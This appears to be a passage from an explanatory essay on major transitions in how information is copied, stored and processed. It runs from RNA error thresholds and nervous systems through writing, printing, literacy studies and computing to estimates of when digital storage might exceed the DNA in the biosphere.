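All five are below the limit, but some RNA viruses may be close to it. The error rates are averages (per infected cell) of estimates that sometimes disagree widely. The highest estimate for poliovirus, 3 × 10⁻⁴, would put its limit at about 7,700 bases, barely longer than its actual genome. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster thought that evolution is fastest at the limit, which could explain why a virus would be close to it (quoted in Altenberg 2019, *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*).

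DNA-based microbes are far below the error threshold. Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap report that viruses, bacteria and single-celled eukaryotes with DNA genomes make about 0.003 errors per genome in each round of copying, whatever their genome size. With *s* = 10, the threshold is 2.3 errors per genome, more than 700 times as many. So the threshold cannot determine the length of these genomes. Larger genomes do have lower error rates per base, as one would expect from the formula, but Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap consider the reasons unclear.

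Some of the difference in accuracy comes from error correction. Most RNA viruses have polymerases that cannot remove a wrong base. Coronaviruses are an exception, because their copying machinery includes an enzyme that removes wrong bases from the end of the growing chain. They also have the largest genomes of any RNA viruses in the review, at 30,000 to 33,000 bases. The bacterium *E. coli* has a further repair system that works after copying. One protein recognises mismatched pairs, and others cut out the faulty stretch of the new chain. The new chain can be distinguished from the old one because the old one carries chemical tags at the sequence GATC. The virus ϕX174, which infects such bacteria, has no GATC in its genome, although about 20 would be expected by chance. Its DNA therefore is not repaired this way, which helps to explain why its error rate is about a thousand times that of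 *E. coli*.

### From better copies to new organisms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information*, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry suggest that major transitions depend on increases in both the amount and the accuracy of the information passed between generations. The error threshold explains why the two go together. At about 1,000 bases per gene, 23,000 bases hold some two dozen genes. That is enough for a virus, which uses its host's machinery, but far too little for a cell. Even the small genome of the parasite *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* has almost a million bases. The last common ancestor of all life had an estimated 2.5 million. If most of those bases mattered and *s* was around 10, the formula requires fewer than about one error per million bases copied. More accurate copying therefore made room for genetic instructions that selection could not have preserved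 before.

It also creates a puzzle about how life began, known as Eigen's paradox. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the error rate of copying without proofreading at between one in 100 and one in 1,000, which limits a sequence to between 100 and 1,000 bases. As *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* points out, 100 bases can encode a protein of only 33 amino acids. Early life needed good enzymes to copy accurately, but the genes for good enzymes were too long to preserve without accurate copying.

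Eigen's own solution was the hypercycle, a ring of short molecules in which each helps copy the next, so no single molecule has to hold all the information. Another answer is that the paradox is less severe than it looks. *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution* cites work by Kun and colleagues, who found that early copying was probably accurate enough because many mutations make no practical difference.

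That finding also exposes the formula's main weakness: it assumes one best sequence and treats all others as equally inferior. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) states that the inverse relation between length and error rate holds only under that assumption. Real organisms have many sequences that work equally well, and some mutations are lethal. Solé and De Domenico note that under more realistic assumptions the sharp threshold can become a gradual decline. The formula therefore gives only orders of magnitude. It shows that a cell could not function with the copying accuracy of an RNA virus, but it cannot be used to calculate exactly how many genes a given accuracy allows.

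The same point explains how the largest genomes can exceed the limit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, more than the 2.3 billion in the example. But an error matters to selection only if it falls where the sequence does something, and only a very small fraction of the DNA of animals and plants codes for protein. Some of the rest helps to control genes, but most of it can change with little or no effect. If only a fraction *c* of the bases matters, the limit becomes

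*L* < ln(*s*)/(*cu*)

If one base in ten is under selection, the example allows a genome of up to 23 billion bases. This limit is only a rough guide for animals, because they accumulate errors over many cell divisions in each generation and reshuffle their genes through sex.

### What neurons added

Animals could coordinate their bodies before they had neurons. Sponges have none, but their cells pass chemical signals to their neighbours, which lets a sponge contract its whole body in a slow "sneeze" that changes the flow of water through it. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* calls this collective coordination and treats it as a "transition zero" that prepared the way for nervous systems. In a large body, however, these signals arrive late and may become diluted or lose their specificity on the way.

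A neuron sends an electrical signal along its length and releases a chemical onto particular cells. The signal can cross a body quickly without stopping at every cell in between, and the same chemical can have different effects on different targets. Vertebrates still have both fast and slow signals. When an animal is frightened, its nerves trigger a response within milliseconds to seconds, while its glands release hormones that act within seconds to minutes and can keep working for hours.

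Nervous systems also made more kinds of learning possible. Learning is older than nervous systems, since the single-celled *Stentor* can learn to ignore a repeated stimulus. In associative learning, an animal connects one event with another. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* describes an animal that salivates at a buzzer because food usually follows, and one that presses a lever to get food. Both act on a prediction, since they respond before the food arrives. Associative learning does not require a brain. *Self-Organisation of Prediction Models* reports that the starlet sea anemone, which has only a nerve net, can learn to associate light with another stimulus. Natural selection can also produce a response to a regular danger, but it takes generations, while an animal that learns can adjust within its lifetime.

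Part of Jablonka and Lamb's case for adding the nervous system to the 1995 list is that it stores, transmits and processes information in a new way, and so meets the information criterion. They admit that they had overlooked the nervous system themselves because they were thinking about information that passes between individuals, and neural signals stay inside one.

Fairly soon, in evolutionary terms, signals also began to pass between animals. Animals that could see and hear one another could communicate without touching or exchanging any material. They could then learn by watching others, and once this learning continued from one generation to the next, behaviour had become a form of inheritance. Social groups based on learning, and later language, depended on it. Szathmáry seems to have had some sympathy with the idea that the nervous system was a major transition. *Early transitions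 in the evolution of cognition* reports that he and Maynard Smith considered adding it to a revised list before Maynard Smith died.

The first half of the argument is stronger for defining a transition because it concerns what nervous systems do, so someone could have applied it to the first animal that had one. The second half depends on what some of that animal's descendants did much later.

### Five ways to control a body

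Nervous systems include structures as different as a jellyfish's nerve net and a human brain. Barron and colleagues classify them by control flow, which is the route information takes from the senses to action and the ways the system can change that route. They identify five architectures, each building on the one before.

| Architecture | Example | How it works | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
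| Decentralised | Hydra, a small relative of jellyfish | A net without a brain links nearby sensors and muscles | Fast coordination of a larger body, simple learning |
| Centralised | Flatworm | Signals run mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining several senses, learning that depends on context |
| Recurrent | Fruit fly | Later stages feed signals back to earlier ones | Working memory, linking events separated by a gap |
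| Laminated | Bird | Several looping subsystems work in parallel and affect one another | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective | Human | The brain can represent and alter its own control flow | Learning better ways to approach a task, efficient use of language |

Each architecture made new abilities possible, but those later benefits cannot explain why it evolved, because natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. Barron and colleagues instead explain the changes by immediate savings in energy. The human brain is 2% of the body's mass but accounts for 20% of its daily energy use. A recurrent network saves energy by sending signals through the same neurons several times, where a one-way network would need extra layers. Once a lineage had such loops, signals could keep circulating after the stimulus had gone, and working memory could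 evolve. The explanation is plausible but hard to test because brains do not fossilise, and Barron and colleagues offer it only as an account of how the changes could have happened.

As with accurate copying, a change in nervous systems that was useful for ordinary reasons also widened the range of what could evolve next. But for nervous systems, nobody has a formula for calculating how much further evolution a given architecture allows.

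Barron and colleagues call the five stages "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that later stages are not necessarily better than earlier ones. A nematode worm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a centralised nervous system is more vulnerable to injury than a diffuse nerve net. A small, short-lived animal also gains little from flexible intelligence.

### Did neurons evolve more than once?

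Barron and colleagues report that nervous systems may have evolved at least twice. Much of the evidence comes from comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. In most animals, neurons are separate cells that signal across gaps, but in one of the comb jellies' nerve nets they merge into a single continuous network. Comb jellies also use a distinct set of proteins at the junctions where their neurons do signal to other cells.

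Whether neurons evolved once or twice depends partly on the animal family tree. Sponges have no neurons. If comb jellies split off from all other animals before sponges did, then either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges lost them. If sponges split off first, a single later origin would explain the neurons of both comb jellies and other animals. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* considers sponges more likely to have split off first, but treats the position of comb jellies as uncertain and leaves open whether their neurons share an origin with ours. It is plausible that sponges' ancestors lost their neurons, since placozoans, tiny flat animals without neurons, have probably lost theirs if they are as closely related to jellyfish as some evidence suggests.

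Many of the parts neurons use, such as the channels that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, already existed in organisms without neurons. A second origin of neurons could have reused these parts, which makes repeated evolution more plausible but also harder to distinguish from a single origin followed by a long separation.

If neurons did evolve twice, separate lineages developed nervous systems independently, and "about 600 million years ago" cannot be the date of one event. That would make the step look less like a lucky accident. It would also make comb jellies a second case for judging the effects of neurons. Comb jellies have had neurons for hundreds of millions of years and their nervous systems are still diffuse, so having neurons evidently does not by itself lead a lineage to brains, let alone to language.

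### Open-ended learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka have looked for a point at which learning became open-ended in the way that heredity did with DNA. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define unlimited associative learning as the counterpart, within one lifetime, of unlimited heredity. An animal that has it could form so many different associations that it could never get through them all. It can:

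- learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a certain smell;
- learn about things it has never met before and has no inborn response to;
- build chains, in which one learned signal comes to predict another;
- connect two events even when the first has ended before the second begins;
- quickly revise how good or bad something is, for instance when a predator moves in near a source of food.

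Birch and colleagues propose this ability mainly as a sign that an animal is conscious, which is a separate and more disputed claim. They think it exists in most vertebrates, in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and in some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies, but probably not in sea slugs or nematodes. If so, it evolved three times. The evidence is incomplete because experimenters have tested the component abilities one at a time. Rats and pigeons, for example, have shown several of them, but Birch and colleagues know of no experiment that tested them together.

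Ginsburg and Jablonka also suggest that associative learning helped drive the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that began about 540 million years ago. Animals that could learn would have moved into new habitats and become better at hunting and escaping, putting pressure on the other species around them. The timing fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit if learning resulted from the explosion.

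Like DNA, what an animal learns can take a practically endless number of forms, but the nervous system has no built-in way to copy it as a cell copies its DNA. An animal may spend years learning where to find water, but that knowledge is lost when it dies unless another animal has picked it up. In their table of transitions, Jablonka and Lamb enter "no" for the nervous system under additional hereditary information, though they note that it created greater potential for such information.

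Some animals do learn from one another. Jablonka and Lamb describe an argument by Eytan Avital and Jablonka that traditions among birds and mammals can last longer than biologists usually suppose, because a group's learned habits support one another. But even a good imitator does not copy the information carrier. A polymerase reads a gene directly, whether or not the cell is using it, whereas an animal cannot read another's neurons. It can observe only the behaviour or its results, and its own brain has to work out the rest.

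## What did language, writing, printing and computing change?

Language lets people learn about something without seeing it happen. The listener still has to rebuild the speaker's knowledge from words, since people cannot read one another's neurons. But a parent can explain which mushrooms are poisonous without anyone eating one, and an old woman can describe a water hole that lasted through a drought before her listeners were born. Language therefore mainly changed how information is copied, although people also use it to plan and argue together, which is a form of processing.

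Better copying lets knowledge build up over generations, for much the same reason that it lets genomes grow. Suppose each generation discovers *a* new skills and passes on a fraction *f* of all the skills it has. The total then levels off at

*a*/(1 − *f*)

Reliable copying can matter more than inventiveness. In an invented example, a group that discovers ten new skills each generation and passes on half of what it knows levels off at 20 skills. Passing on 99% would raise that total to 1,000, while doubling the rate of discovery would only raise it to 40.

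Nobody can measure how much of human history language explains. Speech leaves no fossils, estimates of its age differ by hundreds of thousands of years, and every known human society has language, so there is no group without it for comparison. Language could explain why stone tools became more varied over time, but larger groups, better memories or teaching by example could also account for some of that change.

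### Writing began as bookkeeping

Writing changed storage, and its first users in Mesopotamia (roughly present-day Iraq) seem to have wanted it for accounts. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that it grew out of small clay tokens, which people in the region had used for counting since about 8000 BCE. In her account, the change took four steps:

1. Each token stood for an amount of one kind of goods. A cone, for example, meant a small measure of grain.
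2. By about 3500 BCE, accountants were sealing sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls. Some pressed the tokens into the outside first, so that anyone could check the contents without breaking the ball.
3. The marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, and flat clay tablets replaced the balls.
4. Scribes began to write the number and the goods separately, with one sign for a jar of oil and others for how many jars.

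Specialists accept this account more readily for numerals than for other signs. The earliest numerals look like the marks that tokens leave in clay, but many signs for goods have no obvious token behind them. Specialists disagree less about whether early writing was used for accounting. Roughly nine in ten of the earliest tablets from the city of Uruk are administrative records, and most of the rest are word lists for training scribes. Mesopotamian scribes wrote down little that we would call literature until about 2600 BCE, some 600 years after the earliest tablets.

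Historians often credit writing with much more than better record-keeping. In a history of literacy, Fairservis quotes Ignace Gelb, a scholar of ancient scripts, who wrote in 1952 that "a civilization cannot exist without writing". Civilization and writing did usually appear together, but a growing state needs records, so the state may have caused the writing. The Inca also ran a large empire with knotted cords, which recorded numbers but which no one has shown to be a full written language.

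### Did literacy change how people think?

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) that people in a society without writing adjust the past to fit the present without noticing. Around 1900, British officials recorded the founding story of Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. In that version, the founder had seven sons, one for each division of the state. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and storytellers said the founder had five sons.

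When two versions of a story are written down, people can compare them and notice where they disagree. Goody and Watt thought this habit of comparing accounts helped the ancient Greeks, who had an alphabet that was easy to learn, to separate history from myth and work out rules of logic. But Greece is a single case, and its trading cities and public assemblies, where citizens debated, may also have contributed. Goody himself denied that writing would have the same effects everywhere.

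Psychologists turned the idea into a testable claim about individual minds. In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to sort pictures and objects into groups and explain their choices. Schoolchildren switched more easily between sorting by colour, shape and use, and gave fuller reasons. She took this as a sign of abstract thinking and linked it to written language. But the children who could read were the ones who had gone to school, where they also learned to answer odd questions from adults, so either skill could explain the difference.

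In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) describe how they separated literacy from schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it, having learned from one another without schools or professional teachers. The Vai used it for letters, business ledgers and records of who had brought what to a funeral. About half of those literate in Vai had never had formal schooling, according to the publisher's description of Scribner and Cole's full account, *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981).

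The two psychologists began by giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and reasoning tasks like the ones that had seemed to show an effect of literacy. Adults with more schooling scored better, but people who could read only Vai did no better than people who could not read at all.

They then tested a narrower hypothesis, that literacy teaches people to analyse language. They asked people to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, define words, and reason from the premises of a syllogism. Vai literates did slightly better on some of these tasks, such as explaining the grammatical error. But someone who did well on one task was hardly more likely to do well on another, so there was no sign of a single underlying skill.

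After a year of mostly negative results, they looked at what the Vai did with their script and built tests around that. In one, people learned a simple board game and explained it to someone who had never seen it, both in person and in a dictated letter. The literate men gave far more of the necessary information. They usually began by saying what kind of game it was, much as Vai letter writers begin by saying what the letter is about.

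The Vai script does not mark tone or leave gaps between words, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. In a listening test based on this practice, Scribner and Cole played sentences broken up into syllables, and advanced readers understood them better than anyone else. Literacy made no difference when the breaks fell between words.

The Vai were not randomly assigned to learn the script, so clearer speakers may have been more likely to learn it, which would explain the board game result. This explanation fits the listening test less well, because the advantage there appeared only for the kind of puzzle that readers of Vai solve all the time. The study is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read transforms the mind in general.

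The Vai study is weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, whose argument was about what a society can do with an accumulated stock of texts. The Vai had letters and some family histories, but no body of published literature for people to compare and criticise. Scribner and Cole noticed this limit, and expected broader effects where people use writing for more purposes and more complicated ones. They also complained that earlier writers had confused literacy's effects on a person with its effects over the course of history.

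### How much more did people print?

Printing made text much cheaper to copy. A scribe who wrote 3,000 words a day needed about 136 days to copy a Bible, according to Our World in Data. It also cites the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's comparison of prices in Florence in 1483, when the Ripoli press charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato and a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. The press was therefore about 340 times cheaper per copy. Book prices fell by only about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, because buyers still had to pay for things like paper and transport.

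In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimated how many books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. The table gives their figures as they appear in Tentotwo's chart *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (2011), where a printed book means one with more than 49 pages.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1.8 million | – |
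| 14th | 2.7 million | – |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | No estimate | 217 million |
| 17th | No estimate | 532 million |
| 18th | No estimate | 984 million |

Book output was already rising before Gutenberg, as universities and lay readers bought more manuscripts. If it had kept growing at the rate it did between the 14th and 15th centuries, scribes would have produced about nine million books in the 16th century, but Europe produced more than twenty times that many. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that the doubling time for book output fell from 104 years to 43.

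The medieval figures are uncertain. The two historians started from surviving manuscripts and applied a long series of corrections for lost ones. For printed books, they multiplied the number of titles in library catalogues by a cautious guess at the size of each print run. But the jump is so large that even big errors would not remove it, and the fall in copying costs is an obvious reason for it. The evidence that printing caused far more copying is about as good as any in economic history.

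### Did the press make cities grow?

It is much harder to show that all those books changed anything else. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. It measured success by population because income records are rare. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of that time, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, usually through trade.

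Between 1500 and 1600, cities with an early printing press grew about 20 percentage points more than cities without one. The gap remained when Dittmar allowed for size, ports, navigable rivers, universities, political capitals and the security of property. In the century before 1500, the same cities had grown only slightly faster than the rest, and the difference could easily be chance.

Printers may still have picked places with a bright future. To deal with this, Dittmar used the distance of each city from Mainz, where Gutenberg had his press. Casting metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept as a trade secret, and nobody published instructions until 1540. Most of the men who set up the first presses had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had, and they tended to settle nearby. If distance from Mainz affected a city's later growth only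 through printing, it can stand in for a random assignment of presses:

effect of a press = (effect of distance on growth) ÷ (effect of distance on getting a press)

On a logarithmic scale, each unit of distance from Mainz lowered the chance of an early press by 0.06 and later growth by 0.03. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an effect of about 0.5 for an early press. The unrounded figures give 0.58, or 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century. This is much larger than the effect found in the simple comparison, possibly because cities near Mainz developed a richer print trade, which is not captured by recording only whether a city had a press.

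The estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to more than a tripling of a city's population relative to a similar city without a press. Dittmar reports that distance from Mainz had no statistically significant relation to growth before printing. However, the estimated relation was larger for 1400–1500 (−0.05) than for 1500–1600 (−0.03), and it was not significant only because it was less precise. A version with different controls gave the opposite sign. These data can't rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing somewhat faster.

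Dittmar's account of how printing helped is more specific and easier to believe. From the 1480s, presses printed hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits. The first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. Such books should have been most useful where there was most trade, and nearly all the growth advantage was in ports. Inland cities with a press gained only about 10 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Printers did not favor ports, which were less likely than other cities to get an early press.

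In Germany, where printing began, cities with a press grew only slightly faster than others in the 16th century and more slowly over the three centuries to 1800. Presses had spread the Reformation there, and the wars of religion that followed emptied some flourishing towns. Migration is also an imperfect measure of success, since a city can grow by drawing people from its neighbours. Dittmar gives evidence that this did not happen on a large scale, but his estimate that printing accounted for 18% to 68% of urban growth in the 16th century depends on that being correct.

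### Did printing make texts reliable?

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Eisenstein emphasized printing's effect on texts more than the number of books it produced. She argued that printing stabilized texts that scribes had gradually corrupted. Scholars in different cities could consult the same page, report its mistakes and expect the next edition to correct them. They could also own enough books to compare authorities and combine their ideas. She thought these changes played a large part in the Reformation and the rise of modern science.

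Adrian Johns, another historian, replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed texts were not fixed. Printers pirated one another's books, altered texts without permission, and made corrections partway through a print run, so copies of the same edition differed. No two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 are identical. Readers in 17th-century London had good reason to wonder whether a book was genuine.

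Johns argues that people had to build the reliability we now associate with print. In London, the Stationers' Company kept a register of who had the right to print what, and readers learned which booksellers they could trust. The Royal Society, an early scientific academy, used its own register and journal to settle who had discovered something and when.

Eisenstein and Johns are partly talking about different kinds of accuracy. A press makes the copies in a run much more alike than a team of scribes could, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the type. In 1631 the royal printers in London produced a Bible with the commandment "Thou shalt commit adultery", and every copy from the faulty type had the same error. Cells have enzymes that check a new DNA chain against the old one, but printing had no similar check until printers employed proofreaders and customers punished careless work. Eisenstein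 seems right that print made shared, correctable texts possible, and Johns seems right that producing them required more than the press.

### Why did printing have different effects in East Asia?

Printing alone does not seem to be enough to transform a society, since Asia had it first and the transformation did not start there. Hippe (2015) points out that paper and movable type both came from China, and that Korea had metal movable type long before Gutenberg. The Chinese had been printing whole pages from carved wooden blocks since the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907.

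The writing system explains part of the difference in technology. A European printer could set any text with at most a few hundred different characters, while Chinese has tens of thousands. The University of Oxford's *Movable type* describes printing with movable type as seldom practical or economical for such scripts before modern mass printing. Chinese publishers were better served by wooden blocks, which they could store and use to print more copies on demand. Lin (2013) notes that Chinese printing also greatly increased the number of copies, though its technology and economics were very different from Europe's.

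Neither the choice of blocks nor the lack of an alphabet explains the difference in effects by itself. Korea acquired an alphabet in the 1440s, around the time Gutenberg was working on his press, but Korean officials and scholars went on writing in Chinese characters. The royal court controlled most of the metal type and used it for small official editions. Chinese publishers had a large commercial market, but much of it consisted of candidates for the civil service examinations, who all had to study the same classics. European printers worked across many rival states and, after 1517, rival churches, so a book that one ruler banned could often be printed in the next town.

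East Asia probably produced fewer books per head than north-western Europe in the late 18th century, but the gap was smaller than counts of new editions suggest. *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* (Baten and van Zanden, 2008) reports 538 new editions per million inhabitants per year in the Netherlands and 198 in Great Britain, against about 7 in Japan and 3 in China. These counts exclude unchanged reprints, which a publisher could make from the same wooden blocks for decades. The paper also describes a mass market for books in Japan, which is hard to reconcile with so low a number unless the count misses a lot.

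### A machine for any procedure

Writing and printing left the processing to the reader. A merchant's manual could include a table of the interest on a hundred loans, but someone had to calculate every entry first, and the table was no help with a loan it didn't list. Mechanical calculators could do the arithmetic, but each was built for a narrow range of tasks.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any step-by-step procedure. He first imagined simple machines that read and write symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. A machine that adds one to a binary number, for instance, starts at the right-hand end and needs only these rules:

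- If the square contains 1, write 0 and move one square left.
- If the square contains 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

A simple Turing machine can add one to a binary number, turning 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). Turing showed that the rules of any such machine can themselves be written as symbols on a tape. He designed a universal machine that reads those symbols and does what the other machine would do. Its owner can therefore give it a new task by writing new rules on the tape instead of building a new device.

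The first electronic computers were still awkward to switch between tasks. Operators of ENIAC, an American machine completed in 1945, had to reset switches and replug cables for each new problem, which could take days. From 1948, engineers built computers that kept their instructions in the same memory as their data, so operators could change tasks by loading a different program.

Once a program is copied onto a second computer, that computer can do the same work, whereas someone who copies an arithmetic textbook still has to learn the skill it describes. The copied program is useful only because the computer can run it, just as copied DNA is useful only because the cell has machinery that can carry out its instructions. Copies of programs are also nearly perfect, because a computer restores each bit to a clean 0 or 1 instead of passing on small distortions.

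Turing proved that for some well-defined problems, such as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, no procedure works in every case. A more practical limit on his machine was that somebody had to write the procedure down. People recognise faces without being able to say how, so for decades programmers had little success in writing programs to do it.

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates the growth in storage and computing from how many devices of 60 kinds existed in the world and how much each could do. Between 1986 and 2007, storage grew about 120 times, from 2.6 to 309 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and the capacity of general-purpose computers grew about 20,000 times. By 2007, general-purpose computers could together carry out an estimated 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second.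 An expert with an abacus would need about 50 times the age of the universe to do what these computers could do in one second.

General-purpose computers had 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 but only 3% in 2007, because the capacity of graphics chips and the small processors inside cars and appliances had grown even faster. These figures measure what the hardware could do, not how much it was used, and they count an instruction in a video game the same as one in a weather forecast. They clearly show that electronic computers caused an enormous increase in calculation, but not how much difference the calculations made. Economists looking for gains in productivity found none until the mid-1990s.

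### Institutions and delays

Baten and van Zanden tried to separate the effect of institutions from that of books. They followed eight European countries from the 15th century to the 18th, comparing conditions in one half-century with the growth of real wages by the next. Wages grew faster in countries that published more books per head and in countries whose governments protected merchants' property, and both patterns held when the calculation included both factors. The share of people who could sign their names had no clear effect. In Spain that share rose quickly in the 16th century, but few books appeared and wages did badly.

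With only eight countries, this is suggestive at best, and richer people also buy more books. But it fits the more detailed evidence. Vai literacy improved the skills people needed for Vai letters, and presses helped ports, where merchants could use the manuals. In each case, the new way of handling information helped where people already had a use for it, or had built the schools, markets and registers that gave them one.

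The claim that such steps had very large effects depends partly on which cases are counted. Lists that include printing usually refer to printing in Europe, which was followed by the Reformation and modern science. If they also counted Korean metal type, the typical effect of printing would look smaller and much harder to predict. The effects can also take a long time to appear. For several centuries, an observer in Uruk could reasonably have described writing as a better way to keep track of barley. Early evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the eventual effects will be large or small.

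## Can the transitions be ranked by how much information they handle?

If a milestone's effects can take centuries to appear, it would help to rank milestones by something people could measure immediately, such as the amount of information they handle. If that amount rose steadily from DNA to computers, it would put the milestones in order without anyone having to judge their importance, and it might suggest how large the next one will be.

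Gillings and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to rank the transitions. They compare four stages, which do not quite match the usual five milestones because writing and printing both fall under culture and nervous systems are left out. The table follows theirs and adds a row converting the maximum sizes into bytes.

| | RNA | DNA | Culture | Digital code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit copied | RNA base | DNA base | Speech sound or written character | Bit |
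| Copying errors | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ | Many in speech, fewer in manuscripts, few in print | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Maximum size | 30,000 bases | 100 billion bases | 100 million words | Over a yottabyte |
| The same in bytes | 7,500 | 25 billion | About 550 million | Over 10²⁴ |
| Form of expression | RNA enzymes, early cells | Bodies | Human minds, alone and together | Human and artificial intelligence |

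The maximum sizes are not comparable. The figure for RNA and DNA is the largest single genome, the figure for culture is one encyclopedia, and the figure for digital code is a whole storage facility of a kind that had been planned but not built. Culture ranks below DNA only because its figure is for one encyclopedia rather than a library, since about 45 such encyclopedias would hold as many bytes as the largest genome.

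Copying fidelity matters because of the error threshold, and the table shows a real improvement from RNA to DNA to computers. But the figure of 10⁻¹⁷ for computers seems to come from the 15 to 17 significant digits that an ordinary laptop calculates to, which describes rounding error in arithmetic rather than copying error. Hard drive makers usually promise no more than one unreadable bit in 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵, which is still at least 10,000 times better than the best figure for DNA.

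A digital error rate also depends on how much redundancy the system uses. Suppose a computer stores every bit three times and goes with the majority. If each copy fails independently with a small probability *p*, the chance of getting the bit wrong is about 3*p*², because two copies have to fail. An error rate of one in a million becomes three in a trillion. Shannon proved that better codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes without the redundancy per bit growing indefinitely, as long as the sender stays below a maximum rate that depends on the noise in the channel.

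### When will digital storage overtake DNA?

According to the abstract of Gillings and colleagues' paper, digital information "has reached a similar magnitude to information in the biosphere". But by their own figures, the biosphere held about 2.6 quadrillion times as much information in 2014, and they forecast that digital information would take another century or so to catch up.

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) gives the figure for DNA. It multiplies the number of cells in each group of organisms by the average size of its genome. For example, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells with 3.2 million base pairs each, or 1.6 × 10³⁷ base pairs in all. Plants have far fewer cells but much larger genomes, and hold about two-thirds of the total of 5.3 × 10³⁷ (±3.6 × 10³⁷) base pairs.

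The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Each base pair carries 2 bits, so a byte holds four of them. All the DNA on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes.
2. Digital storage in 2014 was about 5 × 10²¹ bytes, so it has to grow by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁵.
3. If storage grows by a fraction *g* each year, this takes ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵)/ln(1 + *g*) years.

At 38% growth a year, the crossing would take 110 years, the figure in the paper. At 30%, the lower end of the paper's range, it would take 135. Errors in the DNA total matter far less than the growth rate, since twice as much DNA would delay the crossing by only two years at the faster rate.

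Storage does not seem to have grown nearly that fast. Growth of 30% a year from 2014 would have brought the capacity of the world's storage devices to 31 zettabytes in 2021 and 90 in 2025 (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*, from the market research firm IDC, puts the 2021 capacity at 7.9 zettabytes. The storage company Wasabi quotes an IDC forecast of about 19% growth a year, to more than 16 zettabytes in 2025.

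More recent reports give no sign of a recovery. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) described capacity growth as "defined by uncertainty and restraint". In IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026), the price of one large class of business storage rises from about $0.29 to $0.39 per gigabyte between the first and second quarters of 2026, and IDC expects makers to ship less capacity in 2026 than in 2025. The world's total capacity can still rise when shipments fall, because most older devices stay in use.

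Part of the shortfall may come from a starting figure that was too high. *Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2017) gives 4.6 zettabytes for 2014 and average growth of about 30% a year since 1986. That average combines about 25% a year up to 2007 with 47% a year afterwards. For the later period, Hilbert relied on various other estimates, some from a series that also counts data people send but never store. The difference in units does not explain the shortfall, because Hilbert counts bytes after the best possible compression, and compressing IDC's raw capacity could only make it smaller.

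If storage keeps growing at 19% a year from IDC's 2021 figure, it will overtake DNA around 2220. That is hard to picture with present technology, because a 30-terabyte hard drive weighs about 700 grams, and enough of them to hold DNA's 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes would weigh about half as much as Mars. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that the DNA itself weighs 50 billion tonnes, about six billion times less.

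### Do copies count?

Most of the DNA on Earth consists of copies. Landenmark and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every base pair as unique information, and mention that one could instead count only distinct genes. They defend their choice by arguing that even genetically identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings, and that a species dies out if too few individuals remain. Those are good reasons to care how many organisms there are, but someone who already has a sequence learns almost nothing, in Shannon's sense, from a second copy.

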